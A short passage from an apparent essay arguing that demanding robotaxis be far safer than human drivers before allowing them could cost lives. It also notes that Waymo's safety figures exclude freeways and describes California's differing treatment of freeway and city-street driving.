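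Reimer thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. That may be right as a prediction about public opinion, but requiring it before allowing robotaxis could lead to more deaths. If Waymo's figures are even roughly correct, keeping its cars off city streets until they stopped making odd mistakes would mean more injuries in the meantime. The figures exclude freeways, so they give no such support for driving there. California's order also treated the two differently, barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowing them to carry passengers on city streets.
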